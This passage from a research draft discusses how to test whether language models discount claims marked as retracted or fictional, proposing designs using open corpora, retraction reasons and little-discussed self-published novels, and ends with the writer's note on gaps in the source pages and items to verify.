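D would measure the combined effect of notices on the papers, separate retraction notices and press coverage. To isolate the effect of the notices on the papers, the researchers would have to search the training data for each of the three, which is possible only with an open corpus. They should also separate the papers by the reason for retraction. A journal may retract a paper for plagiarism or lack of ethical approval, and its main finding may still be true, so a model that continues to accept the finding is not necessarily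 wrong.

### Why clean cases are rare

If a model repeats a claim from a well-known work of fiction as fact, researchers can't easily tell whether it disregarded a fiction label or learned the claim from unlabelled text. Fans quote passages without naming the book, other sites copy whole chapters, and people summarise plots in the present tense, writing that a character lives in a certain street.

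Commentary on famous stories such as Harry Potter causes the opposite problem, because a model may answer correctly thanks to reviews and encyclopedia articles rather than the book's label. Both right and wrong answers about a famous story are therefore weak evidence about the label's effect.

Obscure stories avoid the problems of repeated copies and outside commentary, but a model will probably learn few details from a story that appears once in a corpus and that nobody discusses. A correct factual answer may then mean only that the model never learned the story's false claim, rather than that it discounted the claim as fiction. The claims a model has learned well tend to have many copies and much commentary.

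Self-published novels may offer a compromise. BookCorpus, a collection of about 7,000 novels used to train the first GPT and BERT, circulated among researchers for years, and many of its books have probably attracted little discussion. Researchers could look for novels that appear several times in an open corpus but hardly anywhere outside the book files, and select plausible claims that no factual page addresses. They would first ask about the plot to check that the model had learned the book. They would then ask about the claims without mentioning the novel, and compare the answers for books whose copies open with "a novel" or a similar label with the answers for books whose copies do not.

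---

This note is for whoever runs the project and isn't part of the section. I left out the early test on retracted papers marked "(authors' post)" because the supplied pages don't include it, and I found no decision on whether the refusal of the related paper covers its findings. The pages also had no documented leaks, satire or hoax cases, or recent TruthfulQA results by category. I wrote the Google AI Overviews case and the details of TruthfulQA from memory, so they need checking before publication.
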